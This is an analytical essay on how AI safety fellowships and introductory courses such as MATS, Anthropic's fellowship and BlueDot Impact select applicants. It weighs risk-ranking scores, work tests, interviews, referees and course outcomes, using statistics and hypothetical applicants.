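MATS's analysis gives neither the reference ordering nor the scoring method behind the risk-ranking score, so the example here is invented. Suppose the reference ranks five risks in this order: loss of control, engineered pandemics, concentration of power, job losses, biased decisions. The score would be the percentage of the ten possible pairs of risks that an applicant puts in the same order as the reference.

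Clara gives exactly this order and scores 100. Emil, who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, puts pandemics first, concentration of power second and loss of control third, then job losses and biased decisions. He differs from the reference on two pairs and scores 80. Another applicant, Farid, starts with job losses and biased decisions and then lists the other three in the reference order. He differs on six pairs and scores 40.

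The scores depend only on the order in which applicants rank the risks, so they don't directly measure concern. Emil would get 80 whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 90%. Farid would still get 40 if he were very worried about mass unemployment. However, people who are afraid of extinction will presumably tend to rank the risks of extinction near the top.

Most literally, the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference ordering, so it is not a direct measure of engagement with arguments either. A person could learn the expected order from a couple of blog posts, while someone who had studied the subject for years could lose marks for concluding that governments using AI to repress their citizens is a greater danger than loss of control. Knowledge of the field probably does raise the score on average, because people who know what AI safety researchers worry about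 can give the same list.

Applicants also explained their choice of top three risks, and those explanations would be much better evidence of engagement than the ranking itself. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* estimates whether AI wrote each answer but does not grade the quality of the reasoning, so an applicant who could defend a ranking looks the same in the data as one who copied it.

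### Did the risk ranking stop mattering once mentors took over?

The analyst thought that people with low risk-ranking scores tended to drop out before the third stage, and that the score made little further difference among finalists. If so, mentors cared little about whether applicants shared MATS's view of the risks, or about whatever else the score reflects.

The AUCs below are for predicting which applicants mentors ranked. The brackets give 95% intervals, which show roughly how far each figure could be off because of who happened to apply.

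| Measure | Whole pool | Empirical finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 0.823 (0.789–0.855), empirical applicants only | 0.678 (0.631–0.724) |
| Risk-ranking score | 0.646 (0.607–0.688) | 0.612 (0.562–0.661) |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 0.597 (0.549–0.646) | 0.573 (0.510–0.632) |
| Number of kinds of AI safety activity | 0.525 (0.501–0.547) | 0.518 (0.494–0.542) |

Between the whole pool and the finalists, the AUC for the risk-ranking score falls by only 0.034, compared with 0.145 for the composite. The risk-ranking score's two intervals overlap for most of their length, which doesn't rule out a fall but gives little reason to say that the signal weakened substantially. Even a real fall might have nothing to do with the selection stage, because the whole pool includes theory and policy applicants, while the finalists are all empirical applicants.

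A better test is to look only at applicants in whom a stream had already shown interest, for instance by inviting them to an interview or a work test. In the lowest fifth for risk ranking, a stream showed interest in 15.8% of applicants and ranked 3.8%, so about one in four of those who drew interest was ranked. In the highest fifth, the figures were 30.7% and 15.1%, or about one in two. If the score had stopped mattering by then, the two proportions should have been similar. The AUCs also suggest that it still mattered, since among finalists the risk-ranking score predicted being ranked (0.612) better than it predicted drawing a stream's interest at all (0.553).

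So the people mentors chose in the end were disproportionately those who ranked the risks as MATS did. It's unclear whether mentors chose them for that reason, and MATS doesn't report whether mentors saw the score. A language model wrote recommendations for mentors based on the application materials, which may have included the risk ranking and the reasons for it, so some of the effect could have come through the recommendations. Even if mentors ignored the ranking, someone who shares the field's priorities is likely to propose research that its mentors find useful, and could win a place with the proposal alone.

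The risk-ranking score may also have been measuring only research ability. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tests this by adding the score to the composite and checking whether the two together predict mentors' choices better. Among the 791 empirical finalists, the AUC rose from 0.678 to 0.705. The interval for the improvement runs from −0.006 to 0.062, so the score may add nothing, or it may add enough to justify one question that takes little effort to include. A coding test added 0.011 and the research-taste test 0.045, but neither gain was clearly above zero.

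The composite score is a slightly better guide to mentors' choices when other measures agree with it. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures each finalist was above the median on: the composite, the coding test, the research-taste test, the risk ranking and past activities. Mentors ranked 16 of the 24 finalists who were above the median on all five, and eight of the 91 who were above it on none. The count treats anyone who hadn't taken a test as not above the median, and only some streams used the research-taste test, so it partly reflects where people applied. Over all finalists, the count predicted mentors' choices no better than the composite alone.

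### Past activities, second attempts and referees

The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, was close to useless as a predictor, with an AUC of 0.518. The analysis of the five measures gives 0.572 for what appears to be the same count among the same 791 people. MATS doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are low.

Mentors may still have considered what applicants had done. The count treats a weekend course and a year of research as one activity each, so someone who had tried everything once would score higher than someone who had done one thing well. MATS couldn't easily examine the activities in more detail, because a fault in the form had swapped the boxes where applicants described their courses and research programmes. Years of involvement was a slightly better predictor, but fewer than 1,300 of the 2,203 applicants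 gave a usable answer.

About a quarter of applicants had applied to MATS before, and they did better than first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 46% of everyone ranked. The analyst attributes most of the difference to the early stages and writes that the gap narrows among finalists, where mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of new ones. The ratio does fall, from 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grows from 9 to 11 percentage points.

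Applying again after a rejection might show commitment to the field, but it might equally show that a person had come close the first time, had done another year of research or had learned how to fill in the form. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they had got, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

Applicants' chances of being ranked also varied with their referees, though the referees may not have caused the difference. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation were ranked about 12 percentage points more often than those without one, the largest advantage for any type of referee. The advantage was smaller for referees from university AI departments: 11.3% of applicants who had one were ranked, against 7.1% of those who didn't. Applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI were ranked less often than those without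 one, at 4.4% against 9.2%. Among empirical finalists, a model using the number and types of referees had an AUC of 0.629, about the same as the risk-ranking score. MATS says mentors could read what referees had written, so a warm account of an applicant's work may have mattered more than where the referee worked.

In the previous cohort, mentors later gave fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the others. But MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found in an analysis of only 59 fellows that the referee's affiliation did not improve predictions already based on the central review scores, which at that time included motivation. If that is right, reviewers had already learned from the application anything they could have learned from the referee's affiliation.

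### Policy and governance applicants

MATS used a different rubric for applicants who chose the policy and strategy track or the technical governance track. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* lists its parts as research skills, analytical communication and soft skills. Analytical communication replaces technical skill, and the research rating has two relevance multipliers, one for policy and one for technical work. This rubric doesn't score stated concern either.

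The composites based on it predicted mentors' choices with an AUC of 0.71 for policy and strategy and 0.75 for technical governance. Research skills were the most informative part. In a sample of 423 applicants with ratings, research alone had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for communication and 0.61 for soft skills. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research ratings, but ranked 32 of the other 332. Some of those 91 may never have reached a mentor, but a policy applicant was evidently unlikely to make up for weak research with good writing.

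Policy streams might care more about an applicant's reasoning on AI risk, since more of their work involves argument. The rubric might reward this through analytical communication, though applicants can show that skill on any subject. MATS also gave 82 of these applicants a work test based on a writing sample. The test's AUC was 0.53, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.69, so it could have been anywhere from mildly misleading to fairly useful.

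### The autumn 2026 round

MATS had little time to act on any of this before the next round. Applications for autumn opened on 12 May, two days after the date on the analysis, according to the timetable on MATS's *Summer 2022* page. The programme now had seven tracks, with new ones for biosecurity and for people who want to found or build organisations. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, applicants chose only tracks at first, and those who advanced picked streams in the second stage.

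A successful applicant describes the process in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026). The first form required a CV, two referees and two essays, one on past experience and one on how the applicant thought about AI safety. About a week later, the applicant received a coding test, a research-taste test and the questions for each stream, with roughly another week to finish them. The applicant had written two mathematics papers and one on automated planning, and had no machine-learning experience on the CV. Under the summer formula, the relevance multiplier would probably have reduced the marks for that research. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant, but the ninth, with OpenAI's safety team, made an offer.

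The analyst had advised MATS to drop the coding test or give it less weight, because in three earlier cohorts the scores had predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. MATS kept a coding test in autumn but changed the task, asking applicants to write code to evaluate a language model's output. This applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently a poor result, but was accepted.

The analyst also wanted to keep the risk ranking as a low-effort screen, and to replace the list of past activities with a question about what people had built, published or contributed. The successful applicant doesn't mention ranking risks, and neither does MATS in its description of the winter 2027 form, though a description that short might leave it out. Empirical applicants now take the standardised tests before they choose streams, so they have to pass a test of technical skill or research taste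 before they can tell a mentor why they want to work on the mentor's problem.

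## What do mentors reward in interviews and work tests?

Mentors rarely explain their choices, so most of the evidence comes from applicants who wrote about the process afterwards. The rest comes from a few mentors who have published what they look for and from the results of the work tests MATS used in 2026. People who write long accounts of applying have usually got in somewhere, so their accounts probably make the process look easier on applicants than it is.

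### Twelve interviews in one round

In 2024, an applicant whom MATS had rejected in earlier rounds applied to its sixth cohort, where applicants could choose among 40 mentors. The applicant interviewed with twelve mentors and got five offers, and noted that both figures were unusual. This round came before MATS introduced its central review.

The application began with a short form, followed by written questions from the mentors. Some questions were about experience or about ideas in AI alignment, others called for a follow-up to a published paper, and a few required a small experiment in code. The applicant answered the questions of 13 mentors, only three of whom offered an interview. Most of the twelve interviews therefore probably came from mentors who hadn't read any such answers. One of these mentors made an offer even though the applicant had skipped the questions for lack of time.

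The applicant concluded that written answers mattered less than expected and that relevant research experience mattered much more. Mentors were most interested in two projects, one on making language models forget hazardous knowledge and one at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on deception by AI systems.

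Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. They most often covered research ideas for a question the mentor planned to study, and mentors often pressed for more concrete versions. Career plans came next, followed by practical arrangements, the applicant's own questions, technical questions about machine learning, and past experience. No mentor asked why the applicant was interested in their stream. The whole process took 31 hours, with nine interviews in one week. It was normal to be rejected after an interview that had gone reasonably well.

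These mentors may still have cared about motive. This applicant had already worked at METR and written about AI deception, so a mentor could have assumed the applicant cared about safety. Someone with Ana's CV might have had to explain why she was interested in it.

### When the written answers count for more

By contrast, the applicant who joined OpenAI's stream in autumn 2026 got the sense that their written answer to OpenAI's question was the main reason for the interview (*My MATS 11.0 application experience*). The answer specified which models to use, how to evaluate them and how early results would affect the next steps. In all, the applicant spent 20 to 25 hours writing about 4,500 words in answer to 14 questions for nine streams.

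The 25-minute interview seemed to mainly test research taste. The applicant presented a paper they had received the day before, then discussed their research interests, including their written proposal, which the interviewer brought up.

The two accounts are compatible if mentors look for signs of research ability wherever they can find them. The 2024 applicant had a record in the field, while the 2026 applicant had no machine learning experience on their CV and had to show research ability in the essay. Both regretted spending time reading their interviewers' past papers, which hardly came up.

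One person who has reviewed applications for MATS and for internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI advises applicants to assume that readers will spend only a few minutes on a first look. This reviewer prefers one clearly impressive project to a list of seven, and wants a link to the code because CV descriptions tend to be too rosy. Ana's corrected experiment would stand out in those few minutes, but Emil's argument takes longer to appreciate and he has no code to link to.

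### Seven programmes, seven kinds of test

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes one person's applications to seven programmes, most of them in late 2025. The applicant got full marks on MATS's coding test, and a mentor they hadn't applied to then invited them to do a work test. They spent three hours on a research proposal and didn't get an offer. They also knew people who got in with coding scores of 480 or 500 out of 600, so many mentors evidently gave the test little weight.

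The same applicant did get into Astra, a fellowship run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation. Astra gave applicants five hours to form hypotheses on a research topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Two organisations also set essays on research questions. A researcher at Google DeepMind then held a half-hour interview. It began with a coding problem and moved on to a proposal that the applicant had made in the application and half forgotten. The applicant explained a solution to the coding problem aloud but didn't finish the code, and felt horrible afterwards, though a different mentor made the offer.

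Two SPAR mentors held short interviews with one applicant about the mentors' projects and the applicant's written answers. SPAR first sent a rejection by mistake, and the applicant got in only because both mentors wrote to ask what had happened. LASR Labs gave the same applicant a two-hour test on machine learning fundamentals, which the applicant found very hard but passed.

ERA was the exception. Its second stage was a recorded interview in which applicants had 30 seconds to think about a prompt and five minutes to answer. The last stage was an hour-long interview with a researcher from a policy institute, who asked difficult, abstract questions. The applicant thought that doing well required a solid understanding of the field and of existential risk, and said the questions made them think more deeply about their own views on AI safety. An interview like this rewards engagement with arguments,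 so it gives Emil a much better chance than a coding test does, if the interviewer is willing to hear a sceptical answer.

### Selection by a research task

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, chooses his MATS fellows without interviews. In the round that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, researching an interpretability problem of their choice. They sent Nanda a write-up and a summary of what they had learned. About 32 people went on to a paid five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda planned to take about eight of them into the full programme, based mainly on the sprint.

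Neel Nanda kept the early deadline and the five-week phase for summer 2026, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025). DMANET is a mailing list on discrete mathematics and algorithms, so the announcement also reached people who may never have visited an AI safety forum.

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. He values clear writing, technical skill, good judgement about which problems to choose, pragmatism and scepticism. A good applicant is sceptical of their own results and looks for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it. In MATS's eighth cohort, five of his eight fellows had little previous experience of interpretability, which suggests that the task identifies people whom a reader of CVs would miss. Nanda still calls the process very noisy. It also takes a lot of applicants' time. Most spend at least 12 hours on it and get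 no place, though some have told him they enjoyed it.

The task doesn't ask what applicants think about AI risk, so Clara would need a good experiment like everyone else. Emil can't program, but he might do better than that suggests, because Nanda encourages applicants to use language models for coding and writing. Nanda wants to see how well people do research with the tools they would actually use.

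### The research-taste test

In summer 2026, MATS gave many empirical applicants a standard exercise instead of a problem of their choice. They had to evaluate an invented line of research about nanobots. In the later version, which the successful autumn applicant took, applicants had about 90 minutes to propose hypotheses about a fictional scenario involving AI and decide which follow-ups to do first. MATS seemed to be looking for people who could reason well without becoming overconfident or giving too much weight to irrelevant details.

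In the summer round, each stream decided whether to use the test, and 393 of the 791 empirical finalists took it. They were already stronger on average, with a mean composite score of 2.68, compared with 2.25 for the others. MATS reports the following results for them:

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
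| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Test scores only weakly predicted which applicants mentors ranked, with an AUC of 0.634 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.694). The composite's AUC among the same people was almost the same, at 0.624. Ranked applicants averaged 54.2 points on the test and the others 50.4. The test's AUC would probably have been slightly higher without the 24 people labelled "Cheated", whom mentors mostly avoided despite their high scores.

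A more serious problem is that streams chose to use the test, so their mentors presumably looked at the scores. If mentors trusted them, even random scores would have predicted their choices to some extent. There is some evidence that the scores weren't random. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two halves of the test, so people who did well on one half tended to do well on the other. The scores were almost uncorrelated with the composite (the rank correlation was 0.03), so a mentor who relied on them would have favoured different people from those with high composites.

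One stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, set its own five-hour research-engineering task. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 people completed it and six got offers. Those six averaged 31.8 points, against 22.2 for the 80 people the stream rejected after the task. Other streams ranked 29% of those 80, so applicants who failed one mentor's test could still interest other mentors. Task scores had almost no correlation with the composite in this small, already selected group.

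### The Anthropic sequence

Anthropic described each stage of selection in its posting for the October 2025 cohort of its fellowship. Applicants named referees who could describe working with them. They then took a 90-minute Python coding test while Anthropic collected written feedback from the referees. Next, they had a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. The final round consisted of a five-hour take-home research project, a half-hour review of it, and a 15-minute discussion of research ideas with a team lead. Anthropic also phoned referees during this round.

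Someone who completed every stage would have spent just over eight hours being assessed, nearly all of it on coding and research. Anthropic doesn't describe any of these stages as a test of the motivation its listing asks for. That motivation could still come up in the research discussion, but the discussion lasts only 15 minutes and also has to cover the applicant's research ideas.

Many applicants never reached an interview. Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) collects four anonymous reports from people who didn't get an offer, and all four describe a coding test and no interview. One of them solved three of four problems and another scored above what Anthropic had said was required, so a good coding score was not enough. Anthropic's email to a third applicant promised a "holistic assessment" of the application, the coding test and the written references. This means an applicant's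 stated reasons for applying could also have counted at this stage.

The same email listed a second coding interview, on working with language models, but not the take-home project. In Glassdoor's *Fellowship Interview* (2026), another unsuccessful applicant describes a vague and very difficult coding interview followed by four or five more rounds. None of these short reports mentions a question about AI risk.

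### The word of someone who has worked with the applicant

Interviews and work tests are substitutes for having worked with a person. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about the people they needed. They thought having worked directly with someone, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, was much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

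They attributed this to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few junior people, so organisations want those who need little help, and hiring the wrong person wastes time they don't have. They gave little weight to professors' references because, as one complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. They wanted evaluations of research taste, speed, communication and independence from AI safety researchers whose standards they knew, and again did not mention motive.

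MATS describes these findings as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study, and they concern jobs. Fellowships exist partly to help people build the record that employers want, so a mentor who required that record from applicants would defeat the purpose. Still, many mentors work at the same organisations and are just as short of time. MATS applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation had better odds in summer 2026, though the reasons are hard to separate.

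Some of the people MATS interviewed said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others would have liked four-week trials, which produce less research but would let an organisation see four or five times as many people. If colleagues can't judge independence in three months, a 25-minute interview can't show much about it.

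### What rejected applicants learn

Most rejected applicants don't find out what went wrong. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, a student who has done some research on machine-learning security describes a year of applying without getting a place. One reply is from someone who advises large technology organisations on AI safety and whose work politicians cited in parliament twice in a year. This person had applied for every advertised fellowship for at least five years and been rejected every time, and neither applicant knows why they were turned down. The adviser's rejections suggest that expertise alone is not enough, but the adviser could have been at the wrong career stage or unlucky.

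*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by an applicant who was rejected by several fellowships before getting into MATS. The rejection letters generally praised the applicant's profile and gave no reason for the decision. The applicant argues that programmes partly reward spare time, because several set deadlines on the same weekend, and reading up on ten or more mentors can take three hours before an applicant answers any questions. Faulty proctoring software adds noise. It ended one of the applicant's timed sessions without explanation, and the application was saved only because the applicant had made a private screen recording.

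Reading rejection letters together might reveal more about what programmes want. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* gathered letters from more than 20 programmes in 2026 and found that nearly all told people to apply again. Many advised them to publish work, and almost half recommended BlueDot Impact. A few were more useful. Constellation described what had made past applicants stand out, and MATS gave one final-stage applicant long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model.

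ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who are too young, overqualified, in the wrong stream or very close to getting in. None of the reasons listed is a lack of concern about AI. This is only weak evidence that concern doesn't affect selection, because a programme that rejected someone for seeming unworried would be unlikely to put that in writing.

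None of these applicants describes telling a mentor that they doubted the case for catastrophic risk. Several say they are keen to work on AI safety, and *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* expresses a hope to reduce existential risk. Their experiences therefore can't show whether a mentor would have rejected Emil for his opinion or enjoyed the argument and accepted him.

### Where motive comes in

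Programmes ask about motive most directly on the first form. For example, MATS has an essay question on AI safety, and Built In mentions that Anthropic asks about research interests. The successful MATS applicant thought the first stage was mostly basic filtering. If so, an outstanding answer would help little, though a weak one might do some harm.

After that, motive comes up mainly in conversation. Questions about career plans were common in the 2024 interviews, and a mentor could use them to find out whether someone meant to stay in AI safety. Someone might plan to stay because the work is interesting or well paid, so these questions test commitment to a career better than they test concern. In its final interview, ERA asks for an understanding of existential risk, which applicants can show whether or not they are afraid of it. The work tests described here measure research and technical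 skill.

In interviews about MATS's summer and autumn 2022 cohorts, seven current or former mentors often mentioned motivation among the qualities of their best fellows. By this they meant the ability to stay energetic and curious when a first idea fails and there isn't yet another to try. Clara's fear might give her that persistence, or it might make each failure harder to bear. The same mentors wanted fellows to have strong, concrete models of AI safety, though some thought people usually acquire these by working closely with a mentor who already has them.

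A mentor may also see little need to test motive because MATS has already vetted the mentors. For winter 2024–25, MATS asked 12 advisers with experience in AI existential safety to rate 87 prospective mentors, and generally accepted those who averaged at least seven out of ten. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, who in turn choose fellows. When the mentor sets the research question, someone like Ana can do useful work on it without sharing the mentor's reasons for asking it.

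## What do introductory courses reward, and do their scores predict how participants do?

A fellowship pays people to do research, so it has an obvious reason to choose those who can already do it. It would be odd for an introductory course to require applicants to agree beforehand with the arguments about AI risk that it teaches. When BlueDot Impact advertised its alignment course for early 2023, it invited participants to evaluate and debate the ideas as well as learn them. Emil, who has thought hard about one argument and doubts it, seems ideal for such a course.

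Organisers might even prefer people who haven't made up their minds. Clara is already alarmed, so a course meant to persuade people to take the risk seriously would achieve little by admitting her. She might still learn what she could usefully do about it.

Courses still have reasons to be selective. BlueDot's discussion groups have about eight people, and someone who hasn't done the reading makes the discussion worse for everyone else. BlueDot also wants more people to work on AI safety, not just understand it, so it cares what participants do afterwards.

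One blogger who had left a job to look for work in AI safety raised their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 50% while studying with the help of a BlueDot course. Another person took an alignment course hoping to hear the arguments for and against AI being an existential risk, found little about them, and came away with much the same opinion. A course that spends most of its time on possible solutions will suit people who already accept that there is a problem.

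A few courses openly require some background. AIS Collab, which runs AI safety courses, designed its Better Futures Fellowship for people who already know about effective altruism or AI safety. According to *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*, the fellowship favours motivated "founder-profile" people, strong generalists and people who want to change policy. BlueDot's courses are larger and much better documented.

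### BlueDot's ratings in March 2024

In 2024 BlueDot checked whether its application scores had predicted how people did on its March alignment course. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, describes the scoring. Reviewers scored each application on several measures, then used some judgement to give it an overall rating from "strong no" to "strong yes". BlueDot usually accepted people rated "weak yes" or "strong yes", and accepted some rated "neutral". It based most decisions on the answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for professionals and against school pupils.

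Jones compared participants rated "strong yes" with everyone else on the course:

| Outcome | "Strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator singled them out as promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If BlueDot's ratings were unrelated to those recommendations, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in 25. With three independent comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that at least one would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck, so this is fairly weak evidence. Facilitators also differed a good deal in how readily they recommended people.

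Jones suggests that two effects cancelled out in the other results. People rated "strong yes" were often keener to learn and get into AI safety, but they were also busier, and many had senior jobs. Some saw no need for a course project because they were already doing similar work in their jobs, so project quality may be a poor measure of what they got from the course. The comparison also leaves out everyone BlueDot rejected, and the ratings might predict results better across all applicants than among those admitted (range restriction).

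### A circular definition of success

Jones also found that reviewers had rated 20% of "strong participants" as "neutral", compared with 25% of everyone on the course, and takes this as a sign that the ratings had some predictive power. But a participant could count as strong because of a high-quality project, a facilitator's recommendation, or a "strong yes" on the application, so the ratings helped define the outcome they were supposed to predict.

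For example, suppose 100 people take a course, of whom 20 have a "strong yes", 55 a "weak yes" and 25 a "neutral". Suppose also that exactly a fifth of each group produces a good project or impresses a facilitator. All 20 people with a "strong yes" count as strong participants automatically, along with 11 of those with a "weak yes" and five of those with a "neutral". Only 14% of these 36 strong participants had a "neutral", even though the ratings predicted nothing.

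Most of BlueDot's strong participants qualified through their projects, so the distortion was probably smaller than in this example. But the gap between 20% and 25% is also small, and the definition alone could easily explain it.

Jones's observation that strong participants write well has a similar problem. The strong participants' applications that BlueDot reviewed were all clear and answered the questions directly. But Jones points out that clear communication was one of the criteria for a high-quality project, and it presumably also helped people get a "strong yes". Jones planned to start using writing quality to decide borderline cases, and suggested first testing the idea on old applications, with a measure of success other than projects.

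### A vague "path to impact"

Jones reread the applications of participants whom reviewers had rated "neutral" but who did well on the course. The main problem seemed to be a vague "path to impact", BlueDot's term for how an applicant will use the course to do some good. BlueDot changed the application form and published advice on the path-to-impact question.

BlueDot probably also rejected people it should have accepted. Jones checked what a few rejected applicants had done since, and found some who had shown strong skills in their applications and were now working in AI safety or seriously trying to. BlueDot's staff had debated whether the aim was to give a place to everyone good or to have only good people on the course. Rejecting a promising person is a serious failure under the first aim but matters much less under the second. In practice, BlueDot rarely had the choice, because it could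 only offer as many places as its facilitators could teach.

Vague plans continued to hurt applicants in the next alignment round, in June. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) reports that 54% of rejected applicants gave too vague a path to impact and 35% misunderstood what the course was about. For an earlier governance course, BlueDot Impact (2024) attributes 37% of rejections to a vague path, 32% to a misunderstanding of the course, 17% to an overly complicated path, and 6% to contradictory goals.

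After BlueDot made its decisions for the alignment round, a language model sorted the rejected applications into these categories, and staff checked samples. The percentages therefore describe the rejected applications, not the reviewers' reasons for rejecting them. BlueDot gives no matching figures for accepted applications, and if half of those were vague too, vagueness wouldn't explain much about who was rejected.

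BlueDot illustrates the criterion with invented sample answers. The vague applicant expects AI to transform society, wants to help make it safer, and hopes to learn about a wide range of topics and become a leader in the field. One of the strong applicants is a product manager at a health technology company who asked a recruiter about a job at the AI Safety Institute, a government body. The recruiter suggested learning about AI safety first.

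Clara would probably have failed here because her path is very vague. She would work on anything that helps prevent catastrophe. Emil's plan to find out what evidence could settle the question is more specific, but he would need to add what he might do next.

One of BlueDot's strong sample applicants hasn't decided between working on global poverty and preventing an AI catastrophe, and another is choosing between AI policy and climate advocacy. Both explain how the course would help them decide. BlueDot was therefore willing to accept people whose main concern might turn out to be something other than AI, as long as they had thought about what to do with their lives.

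### Did BlueDot want people to be worried?

BlueDot Impact did care which risks applicants wanted to work on. Another of its sample applicants works on removing racial and other bias from credit decisions. BlueDot calls this person a "moderate fit", meaning it would probably accept them if they had strong technical skills, but would prioritize people focused on catastrophic risks.

This is a weaker test of concern about catastrophe than it might seem. BlueDot explained that it thought most catastrophic risks were unlikely and that very few people were working to make them even less likely. Emil could agree with both claims and still want to work on these risks.

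Applicants who already shared BlueDot's way of thinking were more likely to get in. In March 2024 BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard about the course through LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and 58% of those who came through 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do the most good. It accepted 14% of those who came through LinkedIn adverts. Reviewers didn't consider the source unless an applicant mentioned it in an answer. Jones thinks the LessWrong and 80,000 Hours applicants did better partly because they were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety, and partly because they had thought about their path to impact.

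Once on the course, 30% of LessWrong readers submitted a high-quality project, roughly double the rate for participants generally, which suggests that reviewers weren't rewarding only the right outlook. Jones suggests that people on the forum are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. If so, that is a kind of aptitude, and reviewers may have been right to notice it. But a project also had to be directly relevant to AI safety to count as high-quality, so familiarity with BlueDot's framing may have helped people with both the application form and the project.

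Applicants who came through a personal recommendation, often from someone in the effective altruism community, were also accepted more often than others. They made up about 51% of applicants and 60% of those accepted. BlueDot accepted only 15% of the applicants who came from the video channel Rational Animations, but 45% of those accepted missed at most one session, the highest rate from any source. A low acceptance rate for a source therefore didn't mean that the people who got in were less committed.

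### What the course could change

Applicants' promises of commitment were hard to rely on. In March 2024, BlueDot set a very high bar for school pupils because earlier ones had attended poorly, and it tried to choose those who were committed. The pupils it accepted still attended only 4.5 sessions on average, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 7.6 for professionals. Pupils can sincerely intend to attend and still miss sessions because of exams, and Jones thinks professionals' more regular schedules partly explain the difference.

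The participants with the best attendance didn't necessarily produce the best projects. PhD students were the most likely to submit a high-quality project, at 27%, and postdocs and professors were the least likely, at 6%. Jones planned to give PhD students priority in the next round. Strong participants also came disproportionately from richer countries, but Jones decided not to select by country because it seemed unfair and the difference might come from education, free time or a reliable internet connection.

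Running the course differently may have mattered more than choosing different people. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 28% of participants produced a high-quality project in June 2024, up from 15% in March. For the June course, BlueDot had kept people in the same groups for the project phase, given them templates and had them set weekly goals. The 13-point rise is much larger than the two-point gap between "strong yes" participants and the rest in March. Jones wasn't sure what caused the rise, and some of it may have come from the new application form or from changes in who judged the projects.

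Jones also treats motivation as something the course should produce. Jones thought participants often finished the course without grasping how serious catastrophic risks could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought were worth working on. BlueDot planned to rewrite the second session to make this clearer. Some participants finished the course without the concern BlueDot hoped for, so BlueDot evidently hadn't admitted only people who already had it.

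BlueDot considered choosing people solely for critical thinking, writing and research taste, and then working on their motivation and knowledge of the field. But relatively few applicants were strong in all three, and Jones thought the course would have to change considerably to suit them.

### Getting into BlueDot in 2026

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists BlueDot's courses among structured introductions with a "low bar", and says it can be frustrating to hear "just do BlueDot" after every rejection. But BlueDot rejects most applicants to its starting course, so some people who follow this advice will presumably be rejected again.

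In March 2025, acceptance rates were 28% for the alignment course, 47% for the governance course and roughly 60–70% for a five-day introduction, according to *Why not just send people to BlueDot*. Its author, who helps run AI safety groups, had met several promising people whom BlueDot had rejected. The author thought BlueDot was mainly interested in experienced professionals from outside the field, and suggested that a young person might do just as well on a local group's course.

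BlueDot Impact expected reviewers for those five-day courses to spend two or three minutes on each application and offered them £30 an hour, according to its early 2025 advert, *AI Safety Course Application Reviewer*. Reviewers had to understand the main ideas in AI safety, and they judged some sample applications before BlueDot hired them. In two or three minutes, a reviewer can see whether a plan is specific but can hardly weigh an argument like Emil's.

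For the *AGI Strategy* course in 2026, BlueDot Impact looks for people who are taking action, such as applying for jobs, going to events, writing, building things or talking to people in the field. It has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest job titles who had already started taking action. Dozens of applicants in every round say they plan to "apply for fellowships", which BlueDot considers too vague. It also uses the application form to guess how someone will behave in a discussion group, and values effort, agency and clarity.

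BlueDot suggests that applicants ask themselves whether they are focused on frontier AI, whether they have a specific reason to take the course now, and whether they will act on it fully within six months. They can answer yes to all three without thinking that catastrophe is likely. But if people haven't started thinking seriously about the risks, BlueDot sends them to a two-hour online course first, so it expects even applicants to its introductory discussion course to be somewhat familiar with the arguments.

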